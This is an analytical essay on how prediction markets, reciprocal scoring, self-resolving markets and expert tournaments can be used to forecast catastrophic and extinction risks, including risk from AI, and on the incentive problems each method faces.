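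The price of a refuge ticket would rise when people became more afraid, but also when interest rates fell or the local economy boomed. To correct for this, Hanson's *Compare Refuge, Resort* proposes pairing each refuge with an equally spartan resort that offers little protection, such as a cheap hotel near an airport with the refuge underneath. Hanson puts the cost of a shelter for 36 people, with supplies for four years, at $2 million, or less than $14,000 per person per year. A subsidised market maker, a dealer always ready to trade, would swap resort tickets for refuge tickets. The number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would be the disaster indicator.

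Suppose a week at the resort is worth $500. A buyer thinks there is a 0.1% chance that she will need shelter during that week, in which case a place underground would be worth $1 million to her. A refuge ticket gives her the $500 stay plus protection worth $1,000 on average. She would pay $1,500 for it, or three resort tickets. If q is the chance of needing the place, V is what the place would then be worth, and r is the value of the stay, then

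ratio = 1 + qV/r.

Doubling every price in the economy leaves the ratio at 3. But we can infer only q times V from the ratio, so it would also be 3 if the buyer thought there was a 0.01% chance (q) of needing a place worth $10 million (V).

Hanson's main aim was to compare policies. The organisers could issue one pair of refuge and resort tickets valid only if a government starts some programme, such as an attempt to cool the climate, by a given date, and another pair valid only if it does not. The two tickets in a pair become void together, so traders who swap one for the other don't need an opinion about whether the programme will go ahead.

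If the ratio is 3 without the programme and 2 with it, the protection is worth $1,000 without the programme and $500 with it. The programme halves the risk only if a place in the refuge would be worth the same either way. It might instead leave the risk unchanged and make the disaster less severe for people outside, so that a place would be worth only $500,000.

Shelter prices could lead to a more dangerous mistake because no shelter protects against everything. *More on Foreseeing Existential Risks* (2011) gives the example of an underground bomb shelter, which would not protect people from a flood. If a disaster would kill the residents too, a place in the shelter would be worth nothing in that disaster, so the risk adds nothing to the price. A policy that halved the risk of a pandemic but tripled the risk of a disaster no shelter could survive would also lower the ratio from 3 to 2. Hanson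 suggests building refuges of several strengths, so that their prices would show how severe a disaster people expected, but even the strongest would have a limit. This limit matters for AI because a hostile system that could kill everyone on the surface could probably also find people sheltering in a mine.

Ticket holders also have to get into the shelter. One reader of Hanson's proposal expected "those in power" to confiscate the tickets if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations. Fox adds in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that holders need time to reach the shelter, and that people must still respect the tickets when holders arrive. Hanson would deal with late arrivals by selling several tickets for each place, in order of priority, so that another holder could take a place left empty.

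Hanson replies to the concern about broken promises that the tickets need only a substantial chance of being honoured. If the staff honoured half of them, the ratios in the example would fall from 3 and 2 to 2 and 1.5, but the protection would still be worth twice as much without the programme as with it. The comparison fails only if the policy changes the chance that the staff honour tickets, and Hanson asks which policies could plausibly do that. A law giving the government emergency powers over food and shelter would be one.

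With only thirty places, the ticket price would depend on what a few rich or frightened people would pay, and Hanson admits that he does not know how to correct for the number of places available nearby. Ticket sales would not cover the cost of the refuges, so somebody would have to subsidise them for the information and the improved chance that humanity survives.

### Near misses and smaller disasters

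Armstrong doubts that refuge tickets would correct complacent traders, because they would learn of their mistake only in the disaster, and then only if the staff honoured the tickets. In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, he would rather have people trade on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving a nuclear power, or accidents in nuclear or biological facilities.

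To turn a forecast of near misses into a forecast of catastrophes, we need to know what fraction of near misses would end in catastrophe. For meteors, we can calculate this from geometry. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so roughly one in 3,600 of the objects that pass within that distance should hit the Earth, or slightly more because of gravity.

Nobody has a similar figure for laboratories. Suppose there are twenty accidents a year and one in 10,000 starts a global pandemic, so the annual risk is 0.2%. Traders would soon notice if the number of accidents was wrong, but they would wait 500 years on average for a pandemic to test the one-in-10,000 figure. A safety rule could also reduce the number of accidents by preventing hundreds of harmless spills, without preventing the few that could have started a pandemic.

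Another approach is to trade on disasters of increasing size. One Manifold user created a series of markets on how many people AI will kill, because he thought that prices on extinction worked more like opinion polls. Prices for smaller disasters might form a curve that we can extend to the largest.

There is some basis for extrapolating from smaller disasters to larger ones. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) notes that the severity of many types of disaster seems to follow a power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in the death toll divides the probability of a toll at least that high by the same number. If traders see an 8% chance that AI will kill at least 1,000 people by some date and a 4% chance that it will kill at least 10,000, the probability halves at each step. Extending the curve gives 1% for at least a million deaths and about 0.07%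 for eight billion.

A small error in the market prices can greatly change the extrapolated estimate. If the price for 10,000 deaths were 2.7% instead of 4%, the same method would give 0.004% for eight billion, about fifteen times lower. A market with few traders could easily be off by those 1.3 percentage points. Prices for larger disasters would help to estimate the slope, but winners are less likely to collect as the disasters get larger.

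The unobserved end of the curve can also account for most of the expected harm. Hanson finds that for wars and earthquakes, the power law implies that most of it comes from events that kill most people on Earth. On the first curve above, each step multiplies the deaths by ten but only halves the probability, so it adds about five times as much to the average death toll as the step before.

Damage from AI may not follow such a curve, because there may be little between limited damage from a system too weak to defeat humanity and extinction from one strong enough to do so. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that Metaculus users, though very uncertain, saw an even chance that an extreme AI disaster would wipe out most of humanity. A modest disaster could also frighten governments into taking precautions. If it did, a high market price on 1,000 deaths might be a reason to think extinction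 less likely.

Forecasters can also work up to extinction one stage at a time. In the discussion under Manifold's extinction question, one participant multiplied five Metaculus forecasts:

- a 50% chance of an early form of general AI by the start of 2027
- a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of that
- a 50% chance that the transition goes badly
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity would go on to kill 95%
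- a 40% chance that such a collapse would end in extinction

Multiplying the probabilities gives 3.6%. The participant thought the true figure should be higher, because the stages are correlated, and warned against taking the result too seriously. Metaculus can score the forecasts about technology as usual, but the last two forecasts concern worlds where few or no forecasters would be left to receive their points, so the incentive problem remains for the stages that matter most.

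Markets on smaller harms have their own practical problems. If a laboratory used AI to design a pathogen that escaped and killed ten million people, traders would disagree about whether AI had killed them, and the creator of the Manifold series had not decided how to rule on such a case. A reader of Fox's post feared that somebody would cause a flu outbreak to win a bet. Another replied that anyone can already buy oil futures and blow up a pipeline, yet terrorists have not raised money that way. The reply is reassuring about existing markets, but a laboratory worker might find it easier to stage a minor accident than to blow up a pipeline.

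### Betting on protective laws

Simon Lermen (2026) suggests that pessimists bet on protective policies, such as a federal moratorium on data centres, an agreement between the US and China on advanced AI, and a federal AI safety law. A pessimist who wins such a bet is more likely to live to spend the money.

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist agree that a moratorium has a 20% chance of passing. The pessimist thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it passes and a 50% chance if it does not. She considers only the worlds in which she survives, and the moratorium passes in 31% of those. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 31 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it passes, using money she would otherwise have saved. The optimist sees no danger and will sell at any price above 20 cents. They can trade at 25 cents and both expect to gain, although they agree about the moratorium's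 chances. An exchange can hold both stakes until the result is known, so neither has to trust the other to pay, unlike the lender in a prepaid bet.

But neither trader thinks the moratorium has a 25% chance of passing. As one reply to Lermen observed, a bet that expresses fear of doom makes the price unreliable as a forecast of the policy. The bet is also weak evidence of fear, because someone who expected to survive regardless but gave the moratorium a 30% chance would make the same trade. If enough pessimists bought, the price would rise to 31 cents, and none of them would gain from buying more.

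Another reader questioned whether money is worth more if protective policies pass. A pessimist who wants money for campaigning or research may have little need of it after an excellent law passes, and may not be able to do much with it if no law comes close to passing. The money would do the most good if a decent law passes or narrowly fails, so she may not know which side of the bet to take. Lermen answered that he was thinking of money for personal spending. But a good law might also make that money less useful, because it might lead to safe and very capable AI, which could make most goods so abundant that money hardly mattered.

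Betting that a law will pass can also give others a reason to block it. If a pessimist bets $100 that it will pass, anyone who takes the other side gains $100 by blocking it, and she can't spend her stake on campaigning for the law in the meantime. At that size the effect is trivial, since companies that would lose billions from a moratorium already have enough reason to oppose it. It could become serious in a market large enough to attract professional traders.

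These contracts need careful wording. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* includes an option for an international AI treaty, which must be legally binding and have at least three signatories. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations, which governments issued after AI summits, would not have counted.

### Why a conditional price can mislead

A government can't learn whether a law would work from a market price on whether it will pass. Hanson proposes a pair of conditional markets, in which trades stand only if a stated condition is met. For example, both markets could pay out if an AI accident kills at least 1,000 people by 2035. The exchange would cancel all trades and refund the buyers in one market if the law did not pass, and in the other if it did. The accident has to be one that people survive, because both contracts would be worthless if humanity went extinct.

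Cancellation lets traders bet on the accident without betting on whether the law passes. Hanson would go further and use the prices to choose the policy, a system he calls futarchy. But the two prices can differ for reasons unrelated to the law's effects.

Suppose a law would halve the risk of such an accident under all circumstances. Suppose also that AI development is equally likely to be in a calm state or an alarming one, and that officials know which but traders do not.

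| State of AI development | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Alarming | 90% | 20% | 10% |

If the law passes, there is a 90% chance that the situation is alarming, so the risk is 9.1%. If the law fails, the situation is probably calm and the risk is 3.8%. Correctly priced contracts therefore make the law appear to more than double the risk. But the law actually halves the average risk, from 11% if it never passed to 5.5% if it passed regardless of the situation.

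Anders_H (2015) raised this objection in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, using an imaginary presidential election. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight uses the example of markets on nuclear war that depend on whether President Trump sends American forces to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Such an order would increase the risk of a clash with Russia. It would also suggest that he was inclined to make other dangerous decisions, and the price would include their risk too.

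Hanson replies in *Decision Selection Bias* that the gap appears only when decision makers act on information that is not in the prices. If everyone in the example knew that the situation was alarming, the contracts would trade at 10 and 20 cents, and the prices would reflect the law's actual benefit. He therefore wants officials to trade in the markets and to announce the time of a decision shortly before making it. He would prefer to have the prices determine the decision directly.

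Dynomight does not think this last step is enough. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds buyers of the other contract. A buyer of B hopes that somebody will find out which kind of coin it is. If it always lands heads, the price rises, the organiser flips it, and she wins. If it always lands tails, the price falls and she gets a refund. So she might pay almost a dollar for B, although A is more likely to land heads.

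Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close. Traders bid B well above A before the announcement, but the closing prices favored the right choice. Hanson accepts this result in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* and blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, information arrives, and then someone decides. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would open a new market just before each possible decision time, with waiting as one of the options. This could work for a company that can decide in an afternoon, but a legislature may take months to pass a law, and much news can arrive after traders set the price and before the final vote.

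Cancellation also makes manipulation possible. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites work by Othman and Sandholm showing that a fully informed trader can sometimes profit by steering a decision market to a worse choice. Suppose policy A trades at 30 cents, but a trader knows it has a 60% chance of success. Policy B trades at 65 cents, which is correct. If the government adopts B, she earns nothing from what she knows about A. So she buys A until it reaches 60 cents and sells B until it falls to 55. The government then adopts A, the exchange cancels her sales of B, and she keeps her profit on A.

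*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias can arise even when officials have no secret information. If traders believe that a city builds giant bronze bulls only in good times, approval of a bull becomes a sign of prosperity, and the bull's market price rises even if the bull is wasteful. Approval of an emergency measure suggests that a crisis is near, so the measure's price falls even if it would help. This second error would be more harmful in a market on catastrophic risk, where most of the policies are emergency measures.

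The piece's best real example is the markets Ford ran in the mid-2000s on whether car features would interest customers if market researchers tested them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that features trading at low and middling prices did much worse than those prices implied. Traders may have assumed that any feature the managers chose to test had some hidden merit. However, the evidence is only suggestive, because some features never reached customers and Ford may have cancelled those trades.

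### Deciding by lottery

Medical researchers avoid a similar problem by choosing at random who gets a drug. Suppose the government sometimes tossed a coin to decide whether to adopt the law, and the exchange honoured contracts only in those cases. The odds of heads are the same in calm and alarming times, so the contracts would trade at 5.5 and 11 cents, which would show that the law halves the risk.

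Making some decisions at random helps little if the contracts also remain valid when officials decide as usual. If a coin flip settled 5% of decisions and the exchange honoured contracts in every case, the two prices would be 8.9 and 4.2 cents, and the law would still look harmful. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise accept. One of his readers asked whether the contracts would then have to apply only to the random decisions, and in this example they would.

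*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a way to use every decision. The decision maker picks an option at random, giving each some chance of being chosen, such as 95% for the one with the better forecast and 5% for the other. Buyers get no refund if their option isn't chosen. If it is chosen and the outcome is good, each contract pays $1 divided by the option's chance of being chosen, which is about $1.05 for the favoured option and $20 for the other. Someone who thinks the less favoured option has a 30% chance of a good outcome expects to receive 5% × 30% × $20, or 30 cents. Her breakeven price therefore equals her estimate of the probability of a good outcome, however unlikely the option is to be chosen.

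*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a similar plan for forecasting which scientific findings would hold up if the studies were repeated. Repeating every study would cost too much, so each might have a 5% chance of selection, with winnings multiplied to compensate. Without random selection, traders would concentrate on the studies they expected the organisers to pick.

It is much harder to hold a lottery over a safety law. If a law would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 10% to 5%, randomly rejecting it one time in twenty would cause 2,500 more deaths on average. Hanson argues that dropping a change at random does less harm than imposing one at random. That is probably true of most business decisions, but it is less reassuring when the change is a safety measure.

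Manipulating prices can also cost little when trades rarely settle. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes officials who choose the contractor with the higher price 80% of the time, while the exchange honours trades only in the 1% of cases decided by a coin. A bad contractor could keep its own price high and get its money back almost every time. It would profit on average even if it risked nearly 160 times the value of the government contract. Wang and Pfeiffer's rules would remove most of this advantage because they give no refunds, so a manipulator pays for the inflated price every time. The rules also require an organiser who can afford to pay $20 on a contract that sold for 30 cents.

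### What people can trade in late 2026

Real-money exchanges already offer many contracts on disasters that people will survive. Pietruska, in *Catastrophe markets*, counts dozens on Kalshi and Polymarket, including one on whether a Category 5 hurricane will hit the US before 2027. Polymarket traders were giving a hantavirus pandemic a 5% chance when a similar Kalshi contract, on whether the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency, was at 7%, according to Scientific American.

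Traders in AI contracts bet on financial questions. By early November, they had put about $319,000 into Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, and the favourite was $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reported on a contract whose buyers will be alive to collect even if share prices collapse. Most trading has nothing to do with AI or finance. *Mantic Monday* found that sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and that one market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week had reached $686,000.

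Extinction markets are small and mostly use play money. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had nine traders and a few hundred units of play money in May 2026, with Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48%. The market closes in 2100, and traders can benefit financially from a correct answer only if someone survives the extinction. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists others, including one on whether an AI that wipes out humanity will settle the relevant markets correctly. A reader commented that many of these are really polls, weighted by how much play money each person has.

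Doom contracts trade well above their theoretical breakeven price of zero, partly because betting against extinction is a poor investment. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay only about 86 cents today for a contract that pays $1 in January 2030 if humanity is alive. So if a few people buy doom contracts to make a point, the price could stay as high as 14 cents on an exchange that pays no interest, even if every serious trader thinks the risk is negligible.

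Some people who bet on extinction may hope to profit rather than to make a point. Manifold's question on extinction before 2030 counts only biological humans, so it would resolve to YES if everyone had become a digital copy, and the copies could collect. One participant was not surprised that the question traded below a narrower one about extinction caused by AI, and attributed this to people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than the general category that includes it.

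Markets on what people will say about the danger can settle in the ordinary way. Kendiukhov created one on whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* is a market on whether the median expert in the next large survey of AI researchers will put that probability above 5%. The market stood at 64% in March 2026, with 29 traders. That price forecasts the experts' opinion, which the survey will measure whether or not the experts are right.

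## Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

An organiser can ask a panel of experts for their opinion this month and, next month, pay the forecasters who best predicted that opinion. The payment does not depend on whether the experts are right or whether anyone is alive in 2100. Economists and computer scientists have used this idea to reward forecasts that nobody can ever check.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

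*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed paying forecasters for how well they predict the forecasts of another skilled group. The organiser recruits people with strong records, splits them into two teams that cannot communicate, and asks both teams the same question. If a forecaster reports f and the other team's median is m, her prize shrinks as (f − m)² grows.

Suppose a forecaster is asked for the chance of extinction by 2100, and her prize is $100 minus $1 times the square of the difference, in percentage points, between her report and the other team's median. If the median is 3% and she reports 5%, she receives $96. If she reports zero, which is always the best report when only survivors get paid, she receives $91.

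She has to predict the other team's median without seeing it. If she expects the others to study the question carefully and report what they find, her best way to predict their answer is to study it herself. The others are in the same position. When everyone does this, nobody can expect to gain by doing something else, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

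Forecasters rewarded for matching one another can also settle on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Guessing zero takes no effort, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. They win only if all three answers match. If they all say zero, none of them can gain by switching alone, and the same is true at 100 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too. The method therefore depends on recruiting some people whom the others trust to make an effort.

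The paper also has a more general model. A forecaster who puts in effort e gets an estimate of the true answer θ, with random error of variance 1/e. She loses α(f − θ)² because she cares about the truth, π(f − f̄)² because of the prize, and C(e) because effort is costly. Here f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts. If the others report their estimates honestly, her own estimate is her best guess of both θ and f̄, so she reports it. With many forecasters the individual errors cancel out, and her expected loss is

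(α + π)/e + C(e).

A bigger prize π therefore makes more effort worthwhile, even though nobody ever observes θ.

Private information can give a forecaster a reason to report something other than what she believes. Suppose she finds an untranslated article that raises her estimate of some risk from 10% to 30%. Each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, and anyone who does will tell their teammates. A team of 50 would miss the article only 0.5% of the time, but a team of 12 would miss it 28% of the time, so her best report with the smaller team would be about 24% instead of 30%. Forecasters could also cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend on the other team, so Karger and colleagues recommend keeping team membership secret.

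Reciprocal scoring has an advantage over conditional markets for policy questions. No real event has to settle the question, so an organiser can ask what would happen if a government imposed a policy tomorrow, and forecasters do not have to consider what the policy's adoption would reveal about the state of the world.

### Two experiments

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the oil price, Covid cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. People in the first group could win $100 for being closest to the real outcomes, and people in the second could win it for being closest to a panel of superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. People in the third group could win $100 only in a lottery that didn't depend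 on their answers.

The people paid to match the panel were about as accurate as those paid to match reality. Their median scores were −0.52 and −0.53, where lower is better, while the lottery group scored −0.34. On another measure, which used the whole range of outcomes that each person considered likely, those paid to match reality did slightly better than those paid to match the panel (−0.61 against −0.51).

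The prize did not always make people good at predicting the panel. The superforecasters' median forecast for new Covid cases in India was about 75,000. The people paid to match them forecast 122,000, further away than the lottery group's 117,000. The benefit may have come mainly from effort, since the group scored against the panel spent a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 for the lottery group. All the questions resolved in less than four weeks, so the experiment shows little about forecasts for 2100.

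A smaller study in August 2020 used questions whose answers nobody could fully check. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of Covid under 13 different policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). Later research supported some of their judgments, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to their view that a strict three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives of any single policy.

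The forecasters also had to predict how many people would die without any new policy, and their forecasts were much too low. Their median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were nearly 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. The prizes depended only on the distance between the teams' forecasts, so nobody lost money for an error that both teams made.

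Most participants appear to have been honest. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of about 15%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, Karger and colleagues argued for using reciprocal scoring for forecasts of existential risk. Later that year the Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger helps to run, tried it in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage they read another mixed team's arguments.

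The organisers used ordinary scoring for questions that would resolve by 2030 and reciprocal scoring for later dates. For the later questions, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Their reciprocal scores depended on how well they predicted those two groups' answers, so participants had no financial reason to misstate their own beliefs, but they also earned nothing directly for being right.

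The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes a fall in population to below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the relevant field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
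| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The organisers also paid people for persuading others, but few participants changed their minds. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the tournament's full report, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs". *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views once there was little danger of an embarrassing result. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. If they had been influenced only by payoffs that depend on survival, their long-range forecasts should have been too low, so conviction seems to have influenced them more than the prospect of a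 score.

The format may also have been at fault. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled that feedback from others usually took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, so the group may not represent their fields.

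Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put the risk from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. These lower estimates would be reassuring if people who predict their colleagues well also predict the future well, but a good score may simply show that a superforecaster knows how other superforecasters think. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

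Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the organisers ask for them. In a separate survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question used percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when it used odds and gave examples of rare events. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but the organisers did not test this.

### How accurate the tournament has been so far

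By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening so soon, and experts 8.6%.

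Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simply assuming that every trend would continue.

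One purpose of the tournament was to identify whose long-range forecasts to trust by checking their short-range ones. So far this has not worked, because people with accurate short-range forecasts gave much the same estimates of existential risk as people with inaccurate ones. The superforecasters' errors on AI are a reason to give less weight to their 0.38% estimate, particularly if they thought extinction unlikely because they expected slow progress. But someone can underestimate how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it will not cause human extinction.

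The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

The institute also looked for questions whose answers could settle the argument about AI sooner. It brought together 22 people in a worried group, whose median estimate of extinction risk was 25%, and a sceptical group, whose median was 0.1%. Karger described the results to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. After 50 to 100 hours of work, participants largely understood each other's arguments but still disagreed. They estimated how much various events by 2030 would change their minds. On average, they expected the answer to the most useful question to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point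 gap.

Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, of an AI disaster such as extinction or the death of half of humanity together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, which makes it hard to resolve by 2030.

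In November 2025 the institute started a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with 339 specialists in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. It asks them for new forecasts about once a month, so researchers will be able to see how opinions change as AI advances, which a single tournament in 2022 could not show. But the panel's track record will still include only events that its members survived.

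### Forerunners

The idea of rewarding people for predicting each other is much older than these tournaments. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers find prettiest. In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, people give their own answer and estimate the share of others who will give each answer. They earn more for answers that prove more common than people predicted. Someone who holds an opinion usually has reason to estimate its share higher than others do, so she should expect her honest answer to be more common than predicted. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays each person according to how well her report helps to predict someone else's. Tests of such methods have had mixed results, partly because participants can sometimes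 earn as much by all giving the same uninformative answer as by answering honestly.

### A market that settles itself

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market that uses its last forecast in place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give a probability. The market has a small chance of closing after each forecast, so nobody knows who will be last. The final k forecasters receive a flat fee. The others earn money if they moved the probability closer to the last forecast, and lose money if they moved it further away.

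Let q be a forecaster's report, q₀ the report before hers and r the last report in the market. She receives

r log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log[(1 − q)/(1 − q₀)],

multiplied by whatever sum the organiser chooses.

Suppose the sum is $1,000, the flat fee is $20 and k is 2. The question is whether a pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity this century, and the organiser starts the market at 10%. The market happens to close after five reports.

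| Forecaster | Report | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20% | $44 |
| Ben | 12% | −$26 |
| Cara | 18% | $25 |
| Dan | 22% | $20 (flat fee) |
| Eve | 20% | $20 (flat fee) |

Eve's 20% takes the place of the outcome. Ben pays $26 because he moved the forecast away from 20%, and the organiser spends $83 in total. If all five had repeated the opening 10%, Ada, Ben and Cara would have earned nothing. This is an improvement on Anna, Bob and Charlie's contest, where they win the full prize if all three say zero.

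The flat fee prevents people from misleading whoever sets their pay. Suppose a market stands at 50%, and a forecaster has a clue that lowers her estimate to 49%. If the clue had pointed the other way, her estimate would have been 99%. She pretends it did and reports 99%. The next forecaster, who knows almost nothing, believes her and also reports about 99%. If the next forecaster's report determined her pay, she would earn much more by lying, because the logarithmic formula gives two people who agree on 99% a higher score (−0.055) than two who agree on 49% (−0.693). When many well-informed people report after her, their evidence outweighs her lie.

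Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with a large enough k, honest reporting is an equilibrium in which anyone who lies expects to earn less. The k that guarantees this depends on what the forecasters know. If each has one clue that is right 60% of the time, their formula gives a k of 6. If some have clues that are right 55% of the time and others have clues that are right 95% of the time, it gives almost 2,000, because it takes many weak clues to outweigh a false report of a strong one. A smaller k might be enough in practice.

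The theorem also assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities and would interpret any evidence in the same way. Rational people who meet this assumption end up agreeing once they have honestly shared their opinions. The superforecasters and experts in the tournament discussed extinction for four months without agreeing, so at least part of the assumption fails for the questions where such a market is most needed.

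Another assumption is that the forecasters' clues are independent once we know the true answer, so that they do not share mistakes. Suppose ten forecasters each have a clue that is right 60% of the time, and all ten clues suggest a disaster. If the clues are independent, they should raise a 10% estimate to 87%. If all ten people read the same paper, they have only one clue between them, which should raise the estimate to 14%. People who study AI risk read many of the same papers, and later forecasters could easily mistake the resulting agreement for independent agreement. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the market on real people, and say that such tests are the most important next step.

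### Asking survivors how lucky they were

Another proposal leaves the judgment to people in the future. Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* is a play-money market that closes in 2100, when a panel of experts is supposed to estimate how likely humanity was to survive from the start of 2024. Traders bet on what that estimate will be.

The panel will give its answer as a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability with two numbers, alpha and beta. These work like counts of past successes and failures, so an alpha of 9 and a beta of 1 imply a 90% chance of survival. By 2100 the panel will have seen humanity survive, which counts as one more success than today's traders have seen. A linked market on alpha therefore subtracts one from the panel's figure.

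This lets pessimists win, which an ordinary extinction market does not, because they can collect if humanity survives and the panel decides that it was lucky. But the panel can report only if humanity survives, so payouts still depend on survival, and subtracting one does not correct for this. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with a 99% chance that humanity survives, or hard to control, with a 50% chance, and that by 2100 the panel will know which was true. The overall chance of survival is 74.5%. Humanity survives more often when AI is easy to control, so the panel's average estimate across the surviving worlds is about 83%. Traders can collect only in those worlds, so they should bet on a risk of about 17%, when the real risk is 25.5%. A panel that knew the odds well would choose large numbers for alpha and beta, so subtracting one would hardly change the result.

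The market had attracted only three traders, few of whom can expect to be around for the panel's decision whatever happens to humanity.

### When everyone is wrong in the same way

Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets pay people before any disaster. Their main weakness is that they reward agreement with informed peers, so a mistake that all the peers share doesn't reduce anyone's reward. In Karger and colleagues' model, every forecaster's estimate is right on average. If every estimate were too low by the same amount, the average f̄ would also be too low by that amount, and the prizes would not change.

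A forecaster who noticed the mistake would earn less if she alone corrected it. Suppose she believes the risk of extinction is 10% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. Under the $100 prize, she would receive $19 for reporting 10% and $100 for reporting 1%.

Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records are unlikely to share a large bias, so nobody should expect to gain by adjusting for one. This defence is reasonable for questions like those on which the forecasters earned their records. It is much weaker for extinction, because short-range accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to people's views on long-range risk. Organisers therefore cannot use past results to find a panel whose views on extinction are unbiased.

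The choice of panel can largely determine which forecast is rewarded. A participant paid to match the tournament's experts should have said 6%, while one paid to match its superforecasters should have said 1%. An alternative is to ask forecasters to predict the views of several groups that disagree, as Scoblic and colleagues suggested in 2021 for questions about China, on which they identified four schools of thought. This would show how far apart the groups are, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

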